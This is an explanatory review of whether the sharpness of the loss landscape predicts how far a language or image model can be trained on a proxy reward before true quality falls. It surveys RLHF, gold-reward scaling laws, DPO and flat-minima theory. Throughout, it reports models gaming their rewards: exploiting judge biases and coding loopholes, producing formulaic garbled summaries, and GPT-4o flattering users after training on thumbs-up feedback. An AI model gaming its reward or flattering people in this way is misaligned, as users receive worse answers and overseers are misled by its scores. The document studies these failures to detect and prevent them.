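# Does the sharpness of the loss landscape predict resistance to reward overoptimization?

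## Learned rewards, the models trained on them, and the shape of a loss surface

Reward overoptimization, which many papers call reward hacking, occurs when training an AI model past some point keeps raising its reward score while the quality that the reward stands for gets worse. It happens because developers can rarely measure that quality, the true reward, directly. They train instead on a proxy reward, which may be a neural network fitted to human judgments, a language model acting as a judge, or a fixed rule such as a check on the final answer to a maths problem.

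A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Researchers call a setting of the weights flat if a small change to it hardly affects how well the model does, and sharp if an equally small change does a lot of damage. They don't yet know whether flatness predicts how far a model can train on a proxy reward before its true quality falls, or whether flatness can be defined so that it doesn't depend on how the weights are written down.

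If sharpness does predict resistance to overoptimization, developers could measure it during training and get a warning without paying for new human labels. The usual checks can miss the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model after adding a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the new version flattered people and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Only some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

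There is also some evidence that detecting reward hacking during training can improve results. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports a test in which the researchers used a reward-hacking detector to choose when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, stopping early gave substantially better results than ordinary training on the same reward model, and better results than adding the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The detector did not measure sharpness, so the test does not show whether sharpness would work as well.

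### From preferences to a reward

The standard way to train a language model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with a team of about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next the contractors ranked between four and nine model-written answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair records which of two answers the contractor preferred.

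To get from pairs to scores, the researchers relied on the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r and that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

When the gap is 0, people are equally likely to choose either answer. They choose the better answer about 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and about 95% of the time when it is 3. The reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, r. Training adjusts the network to lower the Bradley–Terry loss, which is the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the pairs. A pair's loss is about 0.05 if the network scores the winner 3 points ahead and about 3.05 if it scores the winner 3 points behind, so confident mistakes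 dominate the average. The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by giving the contractors' own answers an average score of 0.

A reward model can predict which answer people prefer nearly as well as a person can, if the answers are similar to those it was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the preferences of some of their labelers and tested them on the preferences of the others. The models predicted the preferred answer 69.6% of the time, while the labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. But those tests used answers much like the ones in the training data, and the next stage of the pipeline may produce answers that are different.

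### Training the policy

The model in training is called the policy, because researchers treat it as a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. Training runs in a loop. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. What the loop maximizes, on average over prompts and responses, is

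r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and π₀ the policy as it stood before this stage. If the trained policy has made a response ten times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 2.3 and the response loses 2.3β points. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm equals the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting one. The number β sets the price of moving.

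*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI study that Ouyang and colleagues followed closely, gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from settling on a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that the penalty also limits how much the policy can learn, and that some recent projects with rule-based rewards have dropped it. Flatness is appealing in large part because it might protect the true reward without having to keep the policy close to its starting point.

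Three algorithms are common in this literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), used to train InstructGPT, makes many small updates to the policy and limits the size of each. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) draws several responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy directly to the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

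PPO and GRPO work just as well with a judge model or a rule in place of the reward model. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that changing the scorer does not remove the underlying weakness, because every such scorer compresses what people want into a much smaller signal. For example, a checker that tests only the final answer gives the same score to careful reasoning and to a lucky guess with an invented derivation.

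### Reward training for image generators

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing some of it at each step. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained such a generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, more directly than PPO allows. The generator ran its 50 steps and a reward model scored the finished picture. The reward model is a neural network, so it is differentiable, meaning that we can calculate how a tiny change to any pixel would affect the score. The chain rule extends this calculation back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. Training then changes the weights slightly in the direction that raises the score.

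On a reward that rates how attractive a picture is, this method reached high scores more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning. Sending the gradient back through all 50 steps worked poorly because gradients tend to explode over that many steps. Clark and colleagues got better results by going back through only the last few steps, or even just the last one. The method also needs a reward with a usable gradient. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that when the feedback comes from something like a physical simulation, developers must first fit a differentiable substitute, which adds another proxy between the training and the goal.

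An image generator can be trained by backpropagating the reward model's gradient into the generator's weights. Where the score rises steeply for no good reason, that gradient directly changes the weights. A language model outputs discrete tokens, so gradients can't be backpropagated from the score through the text in the same way, and PPO and GRPO use only the score.

### What overoptimization looks like

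*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives an example of overoptimization in text. The researchers trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, varied the strength of the KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training against the reward model improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. One post came from a 28-year-old in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics. The heavily trained policy's summary opens "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", runs on through several misspellings and an obscenity, and ends with "pls". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a work computer follow nearly the same template. According to the paper, these summaries still convey the rough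 gist of each post. The reward model had captured something real about good summaries, but it also gave high scores to garbled, formulaic writing.

Clark and colleagues trained an image generator with the attractiveness reward, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The images improved at first, but the generator later collapsed into producing very similar, high-scoring ones. The reward scores each image separately, so it does not penalize similarity between images. Randomly switching off parts of the reward network during training, at rates as high as 95%, did not prevent the collapse.

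Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but the proxy no longer matches what users want. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, describe the same failure as a failure of the reward model to generalize. The two accounts are compatible, because a policy can generalize to new prompts while the reward model misjudges its new outputs. Most of the older research on flatness is about overfitting. A flat policy might therefore be expected to earn a similar proxy reward on new prompts, but whether that reward is accurate needs a separate argument.

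### The loss surface

Every possible model with only two weights can be shown as a point on a map, with the first weight increasing from west to east and the second from south to north. If the height of the ground at each point is the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, the map becomes a landscape of hills and valleys, and training moves the model downhill. Real models have far more than two weights, but the same ideas apply.

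The gradient describes the slope of the loss surface at the current weights. It contains one number for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Together these numbers form an arrow pointing in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The arrow's length, called the gradient norm, measures how steep the surface is at that point. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats.

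The gradient is zero at the bottom of a valley in the loss, whether the valley is wide or narrow. Telling the two apart requires the Hessian, a table of how the slope changes as each weight changes. For example, if the loss near the lowest point is 50a² + 0.5b², where a and b are the distances of the two weights from that point, the valley is steep along a and nearly level along b. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 along a, but by only 0.005 along b. The eigenvalues of this Hessian are 100 and 1. Each eigenvalue gives the curvature in one direction, and a step of length d from the bottom in that direction raises the loss by half the eigenvalue times d². Rotating the valley would change these directions but not the eigenvalues. If the largest eigenvalue is large, a small change to the weights in at least one direction raises the loss a lot. This is roughly what "sharp" means, and more exact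 definitions build on it.

For a policy trained on a reward, it is more natural to invert the landscape, so that height is the average proxy reward and training climbs. A sharp optimum is then a narrow peak, and a flat one is a plateau. A landscape can also be defined over something other than weights. Kim and Sim, for instance, examine how a reward model's score falls as the pixels of an image change. A claim about flatness therefore means little unless it is clear which function gives the height and which variables are being changed.

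Compute limits largely determine what researchers measure in practice. The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has a billion billion entries, too many to write out, so researchers estimate its top eigenvalue indirectly or make small changes to the weights and see how much the loss rises. The gradient norm takes even less compute because training already calculates the gradient. It doesn't measure curvature, since a steep, even slope has a large gradient and no curvature, but it is still the obvious candidate for a warning sign. In one small experiment, Ackermann and colleagues saw the gradient norm rise just as a policy began to exploit the language model judging it. They also caution that a proxy reward could have flat peaks in the wrong places, where a low gradient norm would be falsely reassuring.

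## Measuring how far a policy can be optimized before quality falls

Before researchers can test whether the gradient norm, or any other measure, is a warning sign of overoptimization, they need to know when the true reward began to fall. Human labellers could judge this, but tracing the whole curve would require new labels at many points in every run, and the differences between neighbouring points are small. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human labellers. Many later studies have copied this design.

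### The gold-reward design

Gao and colleagues took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They set aside a tenth of the labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score throughout.

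They optimized with PPO, with the KL penalty switched off in most runs, and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights. A larger n means more optimization. The KL divergence of best-of-n is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among a hundred, the top response was a sentence about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, the top response was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Scores for single prompts fluctuate like this, but the average over many prompts follows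 a smooth curve.

To describe that curve, Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting policy as d = √KL and shifted the scores so that the starting policy's average was 0. The gold reward R then followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

In both formulas, α determines the early gains and β determines how fast they erode. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0, but it extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried.

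### Where the curves peak

The gold reward peaks where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β exp(α/β − 1).

The ratio α/β sits inside an exponential in the reinforcement learning case, which makes the peak very sensitive to it. With α fixed at 1, the formula gives these values:

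| β | KL at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | KL at which the whole gain is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 1.4 | 55 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 1.8 | 148 |
| 0.3 | 106 | 3.1 | 786 |

Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak in gold reward from a KL of 20 to a KL of 106, a factor of more than five. For best-of-n, the same change moves the peak by a factor of 1.8. If a developer saw gold reward peak at a KL of 106 with one proxy and trained equally far on a slightly worse proxy with β = 0.4, the gold reward would be 0.7 instead of the 1.8 available at a KL of 20.

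The top of the curve is also broad. With β = 0.4, stopping at half or double the best KL loses less than 8% of the gain. Noisy measurements will therefore give a much better estimate of a peak's height than of its position, so a study that reports only where each run peaked is reporting the less reliable of the two.

### What moves the peak

In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size of proxy. Only β changed, falling smoothly as the proxy grew, so quality peaked later and higher with larger proxies. More preference data also helped once a proxy had about 2,000 comparisons to train on. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. There was weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons resist optimization equally well, even if they differ in size and amount of training data.

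The researchers tried only two policy sizes, and gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training.

Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at any given KL. It made the policy settle closer to its starting point, much as early stopping would, and widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. The same caution applies to later work comparing gradient regularization with a KL penalty.

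Gao and colleagues also give a reason for the fall in gold reward. If the proxy were just the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, optimization would partly select for favorable noise. The gold reward would then rise more slowly than the proxy, but it would never fall. The fall therefore requires another kind of error, and they attribute most of it to outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data, such as answers so long that extra length is no longer a sign of quality. They interpret β mainly as a measure of this weakness in the reward model. To predict the peak, sharpness has to reflect errors of this kind and not just ordinary noise in the reward.

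The gold model is a neural network of the same family as the proxies, so it may share mistakes with them that people would notice. The design also leaves out any difference between what labelers choose and what they want.

### Direct preference optimization

DPO uses no separate reward model, but the trained policy defines an implicit reward. This reward is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy, times a constant that sets the strength of the KL constraint. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) studied DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All three push the implicit reward of the preferred response above that of the rejected one. DPO's loss keeps shrinking as the margin between the two rewards grows, SLiC's reaches zero at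 a fixed margin, and IPO's rises again if the margin exceeds its target.

The researchers trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, at seven strengths of the KL constraint. Instead of using a gold reward, they measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. For all three methods, quality rose and then fell as KL grew. Under the looser constraints, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

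Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The two curves diverge at large distances, so we can't infer from the good fit how quality behaves far beyond the data. *RePO* (2025), which tests another preference-learning method, uses the average implicit margin between preferred and rejected responses in place of √KL and again finds a curve that rises and then falls.

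Policy size made a clear difference here. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly overoptimized at all. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier result, because in DPO the same network serves as both policy and reward model, so enlarging one enlarges the other.

### Revisions from 2026

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one: the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the quality of any others. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of m random responses beats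 the average by about √(2 log m) standard deviations. The KL limit also caps the gain, at √(2K) standard deviations. The limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, because a lower limit leaves information unused and a higher one risks overoptimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data half of this law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. This implies steeply diminishing returns, since the 500-fold increase in data raises √log M by only 40%. Plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, and very slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. The larger limitation here is that they trained no policies. They used best-of-n, up to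 a KL of about 8, and reweighted responses they had already sampled.

Optimizing against an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that select among outputs without retraining the policy. Depending on the conditions, the true reward can improve throughout, rise and then fall, decline from the outset, or decline and then recover. In the simplest harmless case, the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks every output correctly, so selecting on it does no damage.

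### Three different targets

The literature uses "overoptimization" for at least three measurable things, and a predictor of one may fail on the others:

- the KL at which the true reward peaks, which tells a developer when to stop
- the height of that peak, which tells a developer how much the proxy is worth
- the gap between the proxy and the true reward at a given step, which tells a developer how far to trust the current score.

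The gold-reward gain at the peak, the peak's position, and the gap between proxy and gold reward can change separately. When Gao and colleagues enlarged the policy, the gain shrank while the peak's position and the gap barely changed. When they added a KL penalty, the gap widened while the gold reward at each KL stayed the same. A constant offset between proxy and gold reward produces a gap but no peak. A caption in Gao and colleagues' paper confuses two of these quantities, giving α/2β as the maximum best-of-n score when it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.

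Wang and colleagues define the proxy gap for a single output as its true reward minus its proxy reward, but they do not count a gap alone as reward hacking. A separate paper, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), dates the onset of hacking to the step at which the gap and the amount of shortcut behaviour have each crossed a threshold. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, the researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. Onsets differed widely by type of bias. Policies learned to exploit a judge's bias toward a certain tone or vocabulary early, and its bias toward self-praise later.

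### What a predictor has to do

A predictor is useful only if a developer can measure it without access to the true reward. Researchers have gold scores only in experiments, where they use them to check the prediction afterwards.

A predictor of overoptimization must also rank separate runs. Within one run of reinforcement learning, the step count, the KL divergence and the proxy reward all tend to rise together, and the true reward eventually falls. Any quantity that drifts upward during training will therefore look like a warning sign. A harder test is to compare many runs with different reward models or settings, and check whether the true reward peaks earlier or at a lower value in runs where the predictor is higher.

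Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026, *SimHack*) recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of a policy's outputs exploited the loophole. The rate of hacking before training did not determine the onset. They fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training recipes. Predicted and actual onsets had a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect ordering.

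As a baseline, Deng and colleagues used five real runs of each recipe to predict five more runs of the same recipe. The rank correlation was only 0.67, and the median onset was off by 24%. Onset varies a good deal by chance, so comparing one flat run with one sharp run proves very little. A program could detect the hacks in these tasks, but a learned reward model can fail in ways that nobody has thought to look for.

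Finally, a predictor has to provide information beyond KL, which developers can estimate during training from the policy's own probabilities. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with the KL penalty, KL alone determined the gold score as long as the reward model stayed the same, so another measurement could not have improved the prediction. Another measurement could help more when the reward models or training methods differ. For example, PPO needs a much higher KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. Gao and colleagues also point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without raising the proxy or the gold score, and that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot while barely raising KL. A sharpness measure would be useful if it could distinguish between two policies that have the same KL but different true rewards.

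*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) applies this kind of check to a different signal, a score obtained by probing the model. The researchers sorted 200 checkpoints from before the onset of hacking by this score and by their current hacking rate, then looked at the hacking rate 20 steps later. Among checkpoints with similarly low current rates, those with higher scores went on to hack more. The same analysis with sharpness in place of the score, and KL in place of the current hacking rate, would be a fair test of sharpness.

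### Rival signals

The usual measure of a reward model's quality is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs it ranks correctly. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different fractions of the labels flipped, and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. They compared each proxy's accuracy with the share of the possible gold improvement achieved by a policy optimized against it. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. These figures are less certain than 90 pairings would suggest, because the pairings reuse the same ten models. Pairings with similar accuracy also behaved very differently. Under heavy optimization, the gold score hardly fell with one gold model, but with another it fell for nearly every proxy.

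A reward model's accuracy can be a poor predictor of how much a policy improves. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the gain in true reward after one pass of training, with a strong reward model standing in for the true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own outputs had a correlation of −0.28 with the gain. Reward variance, which is how widely a reward model's scores spread over the policy's likely outputs, had a correlation of 0.83, and an average of variance and accuracy reached 0.94. The negative correlation arose partly because the comparison included a perfectly accurate reward model that the researchers had altered to give nearly equal scores to everything. Variance predicts how fast a policy learns but not when further training starts to do harm, and Razin and colleagues note that longer training on a proxy can still end in a decline.

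Scores on public benchmarks for reward models still do not reliably predict policy quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares three benchmarks of how well reward models capture individual users' preferences. The rank correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of policies trained on it with PPO ranged from 0.03 to 0.37. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between the accuracy of the implicit reward and the quality of the summaries. IPO showed a weak relation, but it disappeared when they compared models of the same size, because larger models were better at both. A study that pools models of different sizes could find a correlation between sharpness and overoptimization that likewise comes from model size.

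Ensemble disagreement measures how far the scores of several reward models, trained on the same preferences, diverge on an output. Disagreement suggests that the output lies outside what the training data covered, and Gao and colleagues blame reward model errors on such outputs for the fall in quality. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) introduced the approach in the gold-reward setting. A later paper by Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Models trained on the same data can make the same mistake, which disagreement then fails to reveal. Both papers use ensembles to correct the reward during training, not to forecast where a run will peak.

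The signal most like sharpness is energy loss, which is also computed from inside the policy. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2025) defines it as the sum of the absolute values of the activations entering the network's last layer minus the same sum for the activations leaving it, averaged over the tokens in a response. In four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, energy loss rose steadily during PPO and was higher in responses that GPT-4 flagged as hacked than in normal ones.

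Penalizing the rise in energy loss also improved the results. With Llama 3 8B and prompts about helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with this penalty in 59% of comparisons and one trained with a KL penalty in 11%. Against the strongest of three ensemble methods, the figures were 48% and 15%. But Miao and colleagues had no gold score. They showed that energy loss rises within a run, as KL does, and that it separates bad responses from good ones. They did not test whether it predicts which of several runs will reach peak quality first, or whether it adds information beyond KL.

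## What sharpness is, and why it was expected to predict generalization

Researchers need a numerical measure of sharpness to compare it with KL or energy loss, and they use several. In the table below, L(w) is the loss at weights w, and v is a small change to the weights. The last column gives the value of each measure at the minimum of a simple loss, L = ½λx², with one weight x and curvature λ.

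| Measure | Definition | At the bottom of L = ½λx² |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | the curvature in the direction that curves most | λ |
| Hessian trace | the sum of all the eigenvalues | λ |
| Worst-case sharpness | the largest value of L(w + v) − L(w) for any v of length ρ or less | ½λρ² |
| Average-case sharpness | the mean of L(w + v) − L(w) when v is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every weight | ½λσ² |
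| Gradient norm | the length of the gradient at w | 0 |

With one weight, every measure except the gradient norm is λ times a constant, so they all rank valleys in the same order.

With many weights, the two measures can rank valleys in opposite orders. Close to a minimum, worst-case sharpness is about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue, and average-case sharpness is about ½σ² times the trace. Suppose two valleys have 1,000 weights each. Valley A has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in the other 999, while valley B has a curvature of 1 in every direction. The worst change of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in A and by 0.005 in B. Random noise of the same typical length raises it by about 0.00055 in A and by 0.005 in B. So A is a hundred times as sharp as B in the worst case, but only about a ninth as sharp on average.

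Measured sharpness also depends on how many examples are used to find each worst case. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) proves that if we find the worst case separately for each training example and then average, the result for small ρ depends on the trace, not the largest eigenvalue. In the setting of the proof, the loss on a single example curves in only one direction, so its largest eigenvalue equals its trace, and averaging these traces gives the trace for the full training loss. Two studies that use the same formula and the same ρ can therefore measure different things if they find the worst case over different numbers of examples.

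### Flat minima need fewer bits

The oldest of the main arguments for flat minima concerns how much information it takes to describe a network. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1994 conference paper *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, which they expanded into *Flat Minima* (1997), defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights that all give a similarly small error. They draw a box in weight space around a trained network, within which the error stays tolerable. If weight i can move by Δwᵢ in either direction, the number of bits needed to describe the weights is, up to a constant, the sum of −log₂ Δwᵢ.

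In the valley 50a² + 0.5b², for example, a loss increase of 0.005 allows an error of 0.01 in a but 0.1 in b, so writing down a takes about 3.3 more bits than writing down b. If a million weights each need ten times the precision, the description grows by about 3.3 million bits. Among networks that fit the data equally well, the principle of minimum description length favours the one with the shortest description, because a network that takes more bits to specify can record more chance patterns in the training data.

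The argument assumes that minima of the training error lie close to weights that are good for the underlying task, and that the task doesn't require exactly tuned weights. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested their method on a small classification problem with 200 noisy training examples. Over ten runs, ordinary training gave error rates between 1.1 and 1.4 percentage points above the best achievable rate, while their search for flat minima came within 0.25 points every time. The search also switched off all but one of the hidden units, so this experiment can't separate the benefit of flatness from that of a smaller network.

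### Large batches and sharp minima

A batch is the set of training examples used to compute the gradient for one update. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, and practitioners had noticed that they also tend to produce models that do better on new data. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) looked for the reason in the shape of the loss surface. They trained six networks on image and speech data, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of a tenth of the training set. They repeated each experiment from five starting points and trained until the loss stopped improving.

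Both batch sizes gave training accuracies above 98%, but the large-batch networks had lower test accuracy in all six cases, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. To measure sharpness, Keskar and colleagues let each weight wᵢ move by up to 0.001 × (|wᵢ| + 1) and searched for the highest loss within those limits. They divided the rise in loss by one plus the original loss and multiplied by 100. The small-batch networks scored between 1 and 30, and the large-batch networks between 205 and 925. The steep directions made up only about 5% of the space, so these minima look more like valley A than valley B, and the choice of measure matters.

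Keskar and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients push the weights out of narrow valleys but not out of wide ones. Their results fit this explanation, since the batch size that gave the sharper solution always gave lower accuracy too. But across networks, how much sharper the solution was didn't predict how much accuracy was lost. The network trained on handwritten digits was about 170 times as sharp with large batches as with small ones, and lost only 0.2 points of accuracy. A network trained on 100 classes of photographs was about 33 times as sharp and lost 5.3 points.

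Batch size also changes other things, including the number of updates. With 50,000 training images, one pass through the data gives about 195 updates at a batch size of 256, and 10 at a batch size of 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) attributes the accuracy gap to this difference in updates. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), adapting the number of updates can remove the gap completely. The correlation that Keskar and colleagues found, even if real, doesn't establish that sharpness caused the loss of accuracy.

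### The PAC-Bayes argument

PAC-Bayes theory, which dates from the late 1990s, turns the idea about bits into a guarantee. The guarantee applies to a network whose weights receive fresh random noise each time it makes a prediction. The noise replaces the single trained network with a distribution of networks, Q, centred on the trained weights w. The noise can have any shape at this step, and the simplest choice is Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ for every weight.

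The next step is to choose a prior, P, another distribution over weights. The theorem requires us to fix it without looking at the training data. Suppose it is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, but centred on some other point w₀, such as the random weights from which training began. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, give a version of the theorem that implies the following bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples,

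test error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √[(KL(Q‖P) + log(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1))].

The training error of Q is the original network's training error plus the increase caused by the noise, and that increase is the network's average-case sharpness. For the two Gaussians above, the KL divergence is ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²), the squared distance from the prior's centre divided by twice the noise variance. Up to a change of units, this is the number of bits needed to specify Q starting from P. At a flat minimum, σ can be large without raising the training error much, and a large σ makes the KL divergence small.

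Suppose the trained weights are a distance of 10 from w₀, there are 50,000 training examples, and δ is 0.05. If the network tolerates noise of σ = 0.1, the KL divergence is 5,000, or about 7,200 bits, and the square root is 0.22. The test error of the noisy network is then at most 22 percentage points above its training error. If the network tolerates only σ = 0.01, the KL divergence is 500,000 and the square root is 2.2, which is useless as a bound because no error rate can exceed 1.

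This bound depends on the distance from w₀ as well as on flatness. If one network tolerates twice as much noise as another but lies twice as far from w₀, the KL divergence is the same for both. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) therefore argues that sharpness alone can't guarantee generalization and has to be combined with the size of the weights.

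Choosing σ is also difficult because it belongs to the prior, so we have to set it before seeing the data, but we only learn how much noise a network tolerates after training it. Dziugaite and Roy get around this by choosing the width of the prior from a list fixed in advance, which weakens the bound slightly. They also let the trained network's noise differ from weight to weight. Equal noise in every weight makes sense only if the weights have comparable scales, and those scales depend on how the network is parameterized.

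For networks that separate handwritten digits into two classes, their bounds on the test error were between 16% and 22%, well below the 50% or so expected from guessing. To their knowledge, these were the first meaningful numerical bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples. They were still much looser than bounds calculated from held-out data, which were about 3%.

Researchers who only want to rank networks can use the tolerated noise directly, without the bound. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) uses the largest perturbation that keeps the training error at or below 0.1, and *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) writes the corresponding flatness measure as 1/σ². In the valley ½λx², noise with variance σ² = 2t/λ raises the loss by t on average, so 1/σ² = λ/(2t), which is proportional to the curvature λ.

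The theorem assumes that test examples come from the same source as the training examples. The responses that lead to overoptimization come from a different source, so the bound doesn't cover how accurately a reward model scores them.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

If flat minima generalize better, it makes sense to look for them deliberately. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, propose minimizing the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights instead of the loss at the weights themselves. Finding that highest point exactly would take too long, so each update of their algorithm, SAM, uses an approximation in two steps:

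1. Calculate the gradient at the current weights w and move a distance ρ straight uphill, to w′ = w + ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖.
2. Calculate the gradient at w′, go back to w, and take an ordinary downhill step using the gradient from w′.

For the loss ½λx², the ordinary gradient at a positive x is λx, while SAM uses λ(x + ρ). The extra term, λρ, grows with the curvature, λ.

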